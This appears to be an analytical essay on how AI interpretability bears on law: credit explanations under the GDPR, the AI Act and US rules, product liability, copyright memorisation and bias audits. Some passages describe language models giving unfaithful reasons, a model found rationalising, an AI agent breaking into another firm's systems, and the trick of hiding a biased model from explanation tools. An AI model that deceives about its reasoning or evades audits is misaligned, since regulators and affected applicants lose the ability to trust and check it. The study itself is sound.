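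Conceptual soundness is harder to show for a language model because nobody designed the method it uses, so banks have a reason to want an account of its internals. But the features cited in an alarm are persuasive only if they describe what the model does, and a validator who knew of Korznikov and colleagues' results would have grounds to doubt that they do. Tatsat and Shater write partly about anticipating what regulators will expect, and an expected rule creates less demand than one already in force. For now, a bank's simplest defence of a monitor is a record of how many faults it caught and how many false alarms it raised, and a bank can keep the same record for a plain probe.

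## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

A bank's supervisors want to know whether a model works across thousands of loans, but a customer who is refused a loan wants an explanation of that one decision. Several laws entitle the customer to one, and advocates of interpretability often cite these laws as a reason to fund the research. The main EU and US rules require the explanation to be true, though they never mention weights or activations. For an opaque model, it can be hard to establish that an explanation is true without looking inside.

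### Two court rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect the person about as seriously. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that meant an explanation of the individual decision, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on two disputes about credit scores.

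SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU (2023) held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender draws on strongly, so the agency must explain it to the applicant. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is poor. Under a narrower reading, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender generally wouldn't have the information.

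A similar gap could appear when a bank uses a closed language model to assess applications. The bank owes the explanation but cannot see the model's internals. SCHUFA had a duty because it produced scores for lenders, but it is much less clear that a company makes any decision of its own when it only runs a general model on a bank's instructions. If the GDPR required knowledge of internals, the bank could not comply.

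The other case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019. The company supplied nothing more, and the dispute over enforcement eventually reached the EU's Court of Justice.

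The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and the result it reached. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a customer's data clearly enough for her to contest the decision, even if the system is complicated.

Under the judgment, sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which anyone who can rerun the model can work out without examining its internals.

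A list of active features from a sparse autoencoder would therefore explain a decision poorly to a customer. But the words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is clear but false. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain how the real one reached its result.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer should get the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her verify this information, the expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not make such a list a general requirement. If a company says disclosure would reveal trade secrets or violate other people's privacy, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides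 how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation, as Austria's did.

White-box access is more useful to these officials than to the customer. An authority can have an expert examine a model, and the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs from the company responsible for the decision and from any company that processes data for that company. A bank that rents a closed model may be unable to see its internals, but an authority might be able to demand access from the company that runs the model.

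### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's consolidated text, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The organisation that uses the system, here the bank, must provide the explanation.

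Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, written before the Act's adoption, questioned how much the article would add to the GDPR. The most obvious addition is that, while the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part, such as when a loan officer weighs an AI system's recommendation against other evidence and then refuses the loan.

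Probably few borrowers can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on classifying and building high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter and the amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it.

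However, the rule that classifies a credit system as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before then, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. Someone refused credit by a bank in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

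Consumer groups want a broad interpretation of the right once it takes full effect. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, asks for guidelines under which firms would disclose a system's purpose, the data it used, and how it used them to reach the outcome. BEUC wants firms to volunteer this information, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they think no explanation is due. It also wants explanations to help people spot breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight. These demands, though ambitious, do not include access to a model's internals.

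### Principal reasons in US credit law

US law on refused credit is narrower and more precise. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify a refused applicant within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must give specific, principal reasons, so "you did not reach our minimum score" is not acceptable.

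Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender considered. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender with a traditional scorecard can meet these requirements easily, because the scorecard lists every factor and its points. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave guidance for lenders with more complicated models. Under the circular, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) summarised it, lenders could not use a "black box" algorithm if it prevented them from accurately identifying the specific reasons for a decision. According to a footnote, post-hoc methods only approximate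 a model, so a lender had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

The circular was the closest US regulators came to requiring lenders to understand a model, and the Bureau withdrew it on 12 May 2025. Lenders still had to give reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted.

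Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that ticking a box is not enough unless the reason is specific and is a principal one. If an algorithm refuses people because of their profession, for example, "insufficient income" is the wrong reason to give. Two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the Bureau was creating legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. Lenders can reasonably dispute how much detail the law demands, but they would find it much harder to defend a reason that played no part in the decision.

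### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose a bank scores applicants with an invented formula,

score = 2 × income − debt − 6 × late payments,

where income and debt are in thousands and the bank approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant earns 31,000, owes 8,000 and has two late payments on record. She scores 62 − 8 − 12 = 42, and the bank refuses her.

To find the *principal reasons* for denying someone credit, the bank has to compare her with other applicants. The commentary on Regulation B allows a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed.

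| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Her points against that average | Average of those who just passed | Her points against that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 31 | 40 | −18 | 32 | −2 |
| Debt (thousands) | 8 | 10 | +2 | 11 | +3 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | −9 | 0.5 | −9 |
| Total | | | −25 | | −8 |

Her main problem is income when the bank compares her with all applicants, but late payments when it compares her with those who barely passed. Both answers are accurate, and the bank may choose either comparison.

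A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "with 4,000 more income you would have been approved." This is true, since 70 − 8 − 12 = 50. She would also have been approved if she had no debt, or if she had no late payments.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to choose in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They look for the altered application x′ that minimises

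λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, y′ is the output needed for approval, and d is the size of the change from the real application x. Raising λ makes the search stricter about reaching y′. They measure each change relative to how much that factor usually varies. If income typically varies by 8,000, debt by 5,000 and late payments by 0.5, the three changes have sizes of 4/8 = 0.5, 8/5 = 1.6 and 2/0.5 = 4, so the method recommends more income. It needs only the ability to run the model.

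*SHAP scores* add little in this case. When a formula sums its factors, each SHAP value is the difference from the average, so the bank would get −18, +2 and −9, which add up to the drop from the average score of 67 to 42. If the bank compared against applicants who just passed instead, it would get the other column. SHAP is more useful for models whose factors interact, because nobody can read their contributions off a formula.

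A *description of internal features* is not possible here, because the three weights are the whole model. If the bank instead gave a language model the applicant's entire file, including bank statements and a covering letter, an analyst might report that features for "irregular income" and "recent move" were active, and that suppressing the first turned the refusal into an approval.

The four explanations fare differently under the rules. The table gives the most likely result, since courts have tested few of these combinations.

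| Explanation | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law | Use to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | Partial: names factors, not their effect | Likely, if the bank also describes the AI system's role | Sufficient if true and specific | Shows which records to check |
| Counterfactual | May be sufficient | Partial | Insufficient alone: can omit a principal reason | Gives a target |
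| SHAP scores | Insufficient as raw numbers | Insufficient as raw numbers | Can supply the ranking of reasons | Small until someone translates them |
| Internal features | Insufficient alone | Insufficient alone | Usable only if restated as factors considered | Small until someone translates them |

Which one helps the applicant depends on whether her two payments were really late. If both are clerical errors, correcting them raises her score to 54 and she gets the loan, but a letter that mentions only income gives her no reason to check. If the payments were late, she cannot undo them, and an income target is more useful, though it may still mislead her. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that changing one factor often changes others, and that the model may change too. She could take a better-paid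 job, for example, and lose the points that a real scorecard gives for years of service.

Internal features look most useful for the language model, because free text has no fixed list of factors to rank. But the bank could also make the pay dates in the file regular or remove the covering letter, then run the model again, much as Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts. Or the bank could go back to the formula, since credit data mostly suit the simple models that Rudin recommends.

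### What a refused applicant is owed

Legal rules don't settle why anyone should be owed an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People live under institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. To look after themselves, they need to know the rules well enough to plan, and to know enough about a decision afterwards to object to mistakes or unfair treatment.

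On this view, an applicant is owed more than a statement that 4,000 more in income would have changed the decision. She needs to know the general rule, so that she can plan for it before she applies, and why the bank considers it appropriate. She does not appear to need the model's activations unless they are the only way to discover the rule.

Wachter and colleagues ask less of the decision-maker. They want an explanation to help a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change, and they argue that counterfactuals can do this without disclosing how the model works. This also protects trade secrets and spares the applicant technical detail. The refused loan shows that one counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision, since it can be true and still not reveal the error in the applicant's record. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals,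 which would solve the problem here, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have far more counterfactuals than anyone would read.

Selbst and Barocas raise a different objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model can be *inscrutable*, meaning that nobody can follow its rules, or *nonintuitive*, meaning that people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. Interpretability addresses only inscrutability. Suppose a lender's model marks down people who fill in the form in capital letters, because they have defaulted more often in the past. An analyst could trace every step from the input to the refusal. The applicant would still want to know why capital letters should count against her, and the analyst couldn't learn that from the weights.

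Selbst and Barocas therefore want companies to document the choices behind a model, including what it predicts, which data its developers used and what alternatives they rejected. This seems right about justification, and it considerably weakens the legal case for studying a model's internals. But people must know what rule a model follows before they can argue about whether the rule is justified or fair. If the lender does not know that capital letters matter, its documents won't mention them.

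### Human deciders are opaque too

People accept a loan officer's reasons without scanning the officer's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people have never met. They think explanations of algorithms should give the kind of reasons people accept from one another, rather than describe the system's inner architecture.

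There is good evidence that people can be sincere but wrong about the reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. A loan officer who cites an applicant's income as the reason for a decision could be making the same mistake.

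The comparison does not justify an equally low standard for machines. One flawed model can decide a million applications, while a biased officer handles perhaps a few thousand. An officer who gives a reason is also under some pressure to apply it to the next applicant, and colleagues can object if the officer doesn't, whereas a reason that software generates for one letter need not affect the next decision.

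Machines are also much easier to test than people. A bank can run the same application through a model twice, changing only the late payments, but it cannot do this with a loan officer who remembers the first version. Because evidence about machines is easier to get, it is fair to demand more of it. But this evidence comes from rerunning the model, so this reply to Zerilli and colleagues supports black-box tests at least as much as it supports reading the model's internals.

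### Explanations chosen to suit the decider

The company that refuses an applicant usually writes the explanation too. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for meeting legal duties, because the company and the applicant have opposing interests. The explanation depends on the choice of method, its settings and the data used for comparison, and a complicated model often has no agreed correct explanation. A lender can therefore produce several explanations and send the one least likely to cause trouble.

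The invented loan shows that this can happen without a complicated model or a false statement. A bank worried about the quality of its payment records could compare the applicant with everyone and put income first. Reading internals would not prevent this, since the formula is already fully known, but a regulator could prevent it by prescribing the comparison group.

A dishonest lender can go further and manipulate the explanation itself. Sengupta and colleagues warn that developers can do this with SHAP, and their warning rests on a trick that Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods query a model with artificially altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs and send them to a harmless model, while real people's data went to a model that decided by a sensitive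 attribute such as race. The explanation methods then mostly described the harmless model.

Language models can give false reasons for their answers without anyone intending it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and defended the wrong answer on other grounds. Those models are old, but a bank that asks a current one to explain why an applicant was refused still needs some evidence that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

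The right to an explanation is the best legal argument for studying a model's internals. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and US law requires disclosure of the factors actually considered, but the usual explanation tools can generate a convincing account of a different procedure or different factors. If an analyst could show from the activations what caused a refusal of credit, the lender would have much less freedom to choose which explanation to give.

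The argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers found these faults largely without examining the models' internals. Turpin and colleagues found theirs by changing the order of the answers. An official with access to a lender's model can likewise expose the trick with the detector by running the model on realistic applications that differ only in race. Bordt and colleagues want lawmakers to ask what each duty to explain is meant to achieve, and whether something else would achieve it better. They do not recommend examining internals either.

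Examining a model's internals has a clearer advantage over varying its inputs when nobody knows what to vary. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 apparently guessed its users' native languages. A lending model might make the same guess from an applicant's covering letter and treat people differently because of it, while every explanation the bank sent mentioned only income and debt. A description of the model's activations might reveal the guess to a tester who had not suspected it. The tester could then rewrite the letter to check whether the guess changed the decision.

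The evidence would have to be much better than current methods can usually provide. Natural language autoencoders still make too many false claims for an authority to rely on them when deciding whether a bank lied. Méloux and colleagues found that small networks can have several incompatible explanations. If large models do too, a lender could choose which one to give. Sengupta and colleagues, who favour building models that are designed to be inspected, warn that work on internals can also produce "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

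An authority with a suspicion may still find it worthwhile to examine a model's internals for leads, then rerun the model for proof. A bank deciding how to comply has an easier choice, because it can lend by a formula whose reasons anyone can check. It needs better interpretability methods only if an opaque model predicts repayment so much better that the gain covers the cost of proving what the model did.

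## Liability: proving defect, fault and cause

To get compensation, a person injured by a company's product normally has to prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective (or, under the ordinary law of negligence, that the company was at fault), and that the defect or fault caused the damage.

Suppose an app built on a language model reads diabetic patients' messages and recommends insulin doses. It recommends one patient a dose that is far too high, and the patient takes it and ends up in hospital.

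### What the patient has to prove

The hospital's records will show the damage, and the model's internals are irrelevant to it. The internals also matter little to fault, which concerns what people did, such as whether the company tested the app on realistic messages and how it responded when testers complained. The company's own files are the best evidence of that.

Whether a product is defective depends mostly on how it behaves. In EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An app that often recommends dangerous doses is defective under that test, whatever the mechanism. Examining the app's internals becomes useful if it fails only under a condition nobody has thought of, such as messages that mix two languages, because the patient's lawyers could run thousands of ordinary messages through the app without meeting that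 condition.

Causation has two links here. The defect must have produced the bad recommendation, and the recommendation must have led to the injury. The second link depends on what the patient would otherwise have done, and the model's activations can't settle that. The first link is the kind of question that interpretability researchers study, but a court can often answer it by rerunning the model. Suppose the patient blames a recent update. Language models choose their words partly at random, so experts run her message 1,000 times through each version. The old version recommends a dangerous dose twice and the new one 30 times. If the update prevented no errors, the share of the new version's dangerous answers that are due to the update is

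(30 − 2) / 30 ≈ 0.93.

That could satisfy an English or American civil court, which asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, even if nobody could explain how the update did it.

Rerunning is much harder if the patient blames the training data, because experts would have to retrain the model without the suspect documents, which could cost millions. An estimate drawn from the model's internals might then be the only affordable evidence. Current methods don't yet supply such proof. Vetter and colleagues connected stories about villains with features for misbehaviour, but did not show that a model trained without the stories would have behaved better.

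### Disclosure and presumptions in the new EU rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

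Because the company holds most of the evidence, a claimant who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

It is unclear how far such an order reaches into a model. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the available evidence. Test reports and logs clearly count as evidence. The company that runs the model has the weights at its disposal, but activations usually exist only while the model is running. A court could reasonably decide that a new experiment on activations goes beyond compiling what the company has.

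The patient may not need the experiment, because a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. One example in the recitals is a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

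So the Directive lets a claimant win without interpretability evidence. Better interpretability methods could harm claimants, because a company could argue that proof is no longer excessively difficult once a cheap and reliable tool exists. But courts judge the difficulty case by case, and a patient without access to the model's weights could reply that she cannot use the tool.

### What the evidence is worth to the producer

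A presumption gives the company a reason to buy interpretability for its defence. Suppose courts apply the presumption in 60% of the claims against it, and each claim it then loses costs €500,000. In a quarter of those cases the product was in fact blameless, and evidence from internals would persuade the court in half of the blameless cases. The evidence is then worth

0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 × €500,000 = €37,500

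per claim. But if logs and reruns would have persuaded the court in 40% of the blameless cases anyway, internals add only 10 percentage points, worth €7,500 per claim. An expert witness could easily charge more than that.

In the other three quarters of cases, the product was at fault and an honest investigation wouldn't help the defence. So after an accident, a producer has good reason to pay for methods that clear its product and much less reason to pay for methods that reveal its faults. It may also show the court only the favourable results, unless the claimant obtains the others through disclosure.

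A model's internals may be more useful in disputes between companies. If the insulin app runs on another firm's language model and that model was defective, the patient can claim full compensation from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The model's developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. Each company therefore wants to show that the fault began with the other. They could start by running the model without the app maker's prompt, but if the app maker also fine-tuned the model, comparing activations before and after fine-tuning might show what it changed. Both companies can afford experts, and at least the developer has the model's weights.

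### Late countries and uncovered losses

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December. Where a country is late, a patient generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

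The national versions also differ on the presumption that matters most for AI. Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, so a claimant there might need to show only that proof is difficult. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the Directive permits this, since it generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

Many losses fall outside the Directive. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan, or a company's loss when another firm's AI agent breaks into its systems, as happened in 2026. Claims for these losses depend on other law, such as negligence, where the claimant has to prove fault.

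In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and the AI system's output. Proving that link is where a claimant would otherwise be most likely to need evidence about how the model works. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw little prospect of agreement among governments. For now, this leaves claimants who must prove fault with the weakest means of getting evidence about a model's internals, although they have the most use for it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the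 European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

### Whether a model contains a song

Copyright disputes have come closest to requiring a court to decide what is inside a model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025, holding that memorised lyrics amount to copies both in the model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that OpenAI's models held the lyrics only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the models could produce recognisable lyrics.

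The proof that ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics came from its outputs. According to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with what the model writes in response to a simple prompt. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. Such high probabilities are strong evidence. If a model gives each of 50 tokens in a lyric a probability of 98%, it will write the whole passage in 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of attempts, which coincidence can't explain. At 30% per token, the chance would be about 7 in 10²⁷. Calculating these figures doesn't require locating the song in the model's weights.

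A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom after training it elsewhere. The judge rejected the argument because the weights did not store any of Getty's photographs and never had. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

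The two courts disagree less than it seems. Getty accepted that the finished model held no copies and argued that the law didn't require any, so the judge did not have to decide whether the weights contained copies. GEMA's case involved songs whose lyrics the model could reproduce. A model can memorise some works and not others, and the courts also applied different statutes.

German scholars are divided over the Munich ruling. Förster (2026) notes that Hofmann finds it convincing in essence, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating incidental memorisation as copying. Researchers could partly test Peukert's claim by looking for a small set of weights that, when disabled, left the model unable to reproduce one song but otherwise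 unchanged. Those weights would represent that song in a fairly strong sense. But a court would not need this experiment if it cared only whether the song could be recovered.

Evidence from a model's internals might help a defendant more than a claimant. Failing to extract a work through prompts can't prove that the model has not memorised it, since another prompt might succeed. A reliable way to search the weights could settle the question, but no current method can show that a work is absent.

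OpenAI's appeal was still pending when the Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. The court ordered Suno to stop copying songs without permission, including for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026), but the ruling was not yet final. Suno had conceded that it used "Forever Young" during development, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de, so GEMA did not need evidence from the model's internals to prove it. No published judgment seems to have relied on a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool.

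### Would a court accept the evidence?

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges have asked whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

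A probe could do fairly well on error rates, since an expert can measure them on labelled examples. But an error rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. Google found that a probe that works on short prompts can fail on very long ones. A lawyer would also point out that detecting information in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

Experiments that alter the activations are easier to defend. An expert could suppress a feature, report how the recommended insulin dose changed, and repeat the test with random directions as a control. The other side could run the same test if it had access to the model. But nobody has set standards for choosing the layer, the strength of the intervention or the features to test, and that freedom can make an error rate meaningless. If a test wrongly implicates 5% of irrelevant features and an expert tries 1,000 of them, about 50 will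 be wrongly implicated, and the expert can present the one that most helps their case.

Natural language autoencoders are the furthest from passing, because their descriptions contain too many false claims. A court would probably reject such a description as proof of why a model acted as it did, though it might accept an experiment that confirmed the description.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary opened the draft for comment in August 2025, and the rule could not take effect before December 2027. An autoencoder's description is machine-generated evidence, so under the draft a party could not avoid scrutiny by submitting the printout alone. The insulin app's recommendation is different because the patient would offer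 it to show what the app told her, not to show that the app's analysis was correct.

German courts have no comparable test for excluding expert methods. Judges weigh the evidence freely and often appoint their own expert, so they would be more likely to discount a weak interpretation than to exclude it. A court-appointed expert has less reason than a party's expert to search for a feature that favors one side.

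Experts for either side first need access to the system. Grozdanovski (2024) draws lessons about evidence from two US criminal cases over opaque software. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, with warnings, although the software's developer kept the method secret. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access to the source code of a DNA analysis program. *Pickett* is the more useful precedent for someone who wants to inspect a model, but an expert would learn much less from access to a model's weights alone, because people don't write weights as they write source code.

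### The danger of finding out

Liability can also discourage a company from studying its model's internals, because the company may find a fault, fail to repair it in time and leave a record that a later claimant can use. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and in 1978 a California jury awarded a burned passenger $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Without evidence of what Ford knew, the company might still have had to compensate the passenger, but punitive damages would have been much harder to justify.

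Unreliable tools make the problem worse. Anthropic's tools found signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5 in about 97 cases, which the company considered only weakly suggestive. A claimant's lawyer would use each case as an exhibit, because the company's own tools appear to show the model making excuses.

For claims under the Product Liability Directive, however, a company gains little from ignorance. It can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, but that state is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. Every published advance in interpretability therefore narrows the defence for all producers, including those that never use the method. Finland excludes the defence, so a producer there can be liable even for a defect that no one could have discovered.

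The company also remains responsible for software it still controls after release, so finding a fault early lets it prevent claims it would otherwise have to pay. Under the Directive, fixing the fault by releasing a better version does not by itself make the old version defective.

In negligence law, a company's ignorance protects it only if that ignorance was reasonable. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. German courts similarly expect manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. Neither rule yet obliges a company to use a sparse autoencoder, which is hard to call a sensible precaution while plain probes and output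 tests often do better. But a company that already runs a probe for other reasons would struggle to justify ignoring its alarms.

Insurers could encourage companies to investigate their models or discourage them from doing so. An insurer that pays for accidents wants to know about faults, so it could require investigation as a condition of cover or charge less to companies that investigate. But insurers also commonly ask applicants to declare known problems and may refuse to pay if an applicant concealed one, which gives a company another reason not to look for problems before buying cover. A discount for investigating would have to outweigh that risk, and an insurer may be content with output tests and a record of past claims.

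The danger is greatest where knowledge can lead to punitive damages, as in the United States, and smallest under strict liability. A company may also investigate in secret. If it does so through its lawyers, legal privilege may keep the results from claimants, and under the Directive's recitals courts should protect privileged information. The company could then repair its own product without other developers of similar models learning about the fault.

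## Auditing a model for bias

The law sometimes requires companies to look for faults in their models that they would rather not know about. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent bias audit before letting an automated tool play a large part in hiring or promotion. A bias audit checks whether a system treats people differently according to a *protected trait*, such as race or sex, which the law forbids employers to hold against anyone. Bias is a promising case for interpretability because researchers have edited models' activations to remove a bias that written instructions had not removed.

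### Three questions an audit can ask

A model can pass one check for bias and fail another. An auditor can compare outcomes between groups, such as the shares of women and men whom a hiring tool invites to interview. The auditor can also run a *paired test*, submitting the same application twice with only the protected trait changed, to see whether the decision changes. A third option is to look inside the model to find out whether it represents the trait and uses it.

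Suppose a tool invites 90 of 200 women and 120 of 200 men, which is 45% and 60%. The ratio is

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination, but this is only a rule of thumb. If the tool had invited 9 of 20 women and 12 of 20 men, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the tool is a single rule that requires five years of unbroken employment, and more of the women than the men took time off to raise children. The tool never receives an applicant's sex, and nothing in the rule represents it. Changing "Anna" to "Andrew" on the form makes no difference, yet the ratio is still 0.75.

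Equal outcomes can also hide a bias. A model might favour women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs. If the two preferences cancel out, men and women have the same overall selection rate, even though swapping the name on an application would often reverse the decision.

A model may encode a trait without using it to make decisions. Almost any language model must represent sex, since it has to choose between "he" and "she", so a probe that detects sex in the activations is very weak evidence of bias. An auditor also has to alter the representation and see whether the model's decisions change.

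### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with paired tests. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers and changed the names and pronouns so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or a White candidate, and from a man or a woman. They then asked language models whether to interview the candidate. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models.

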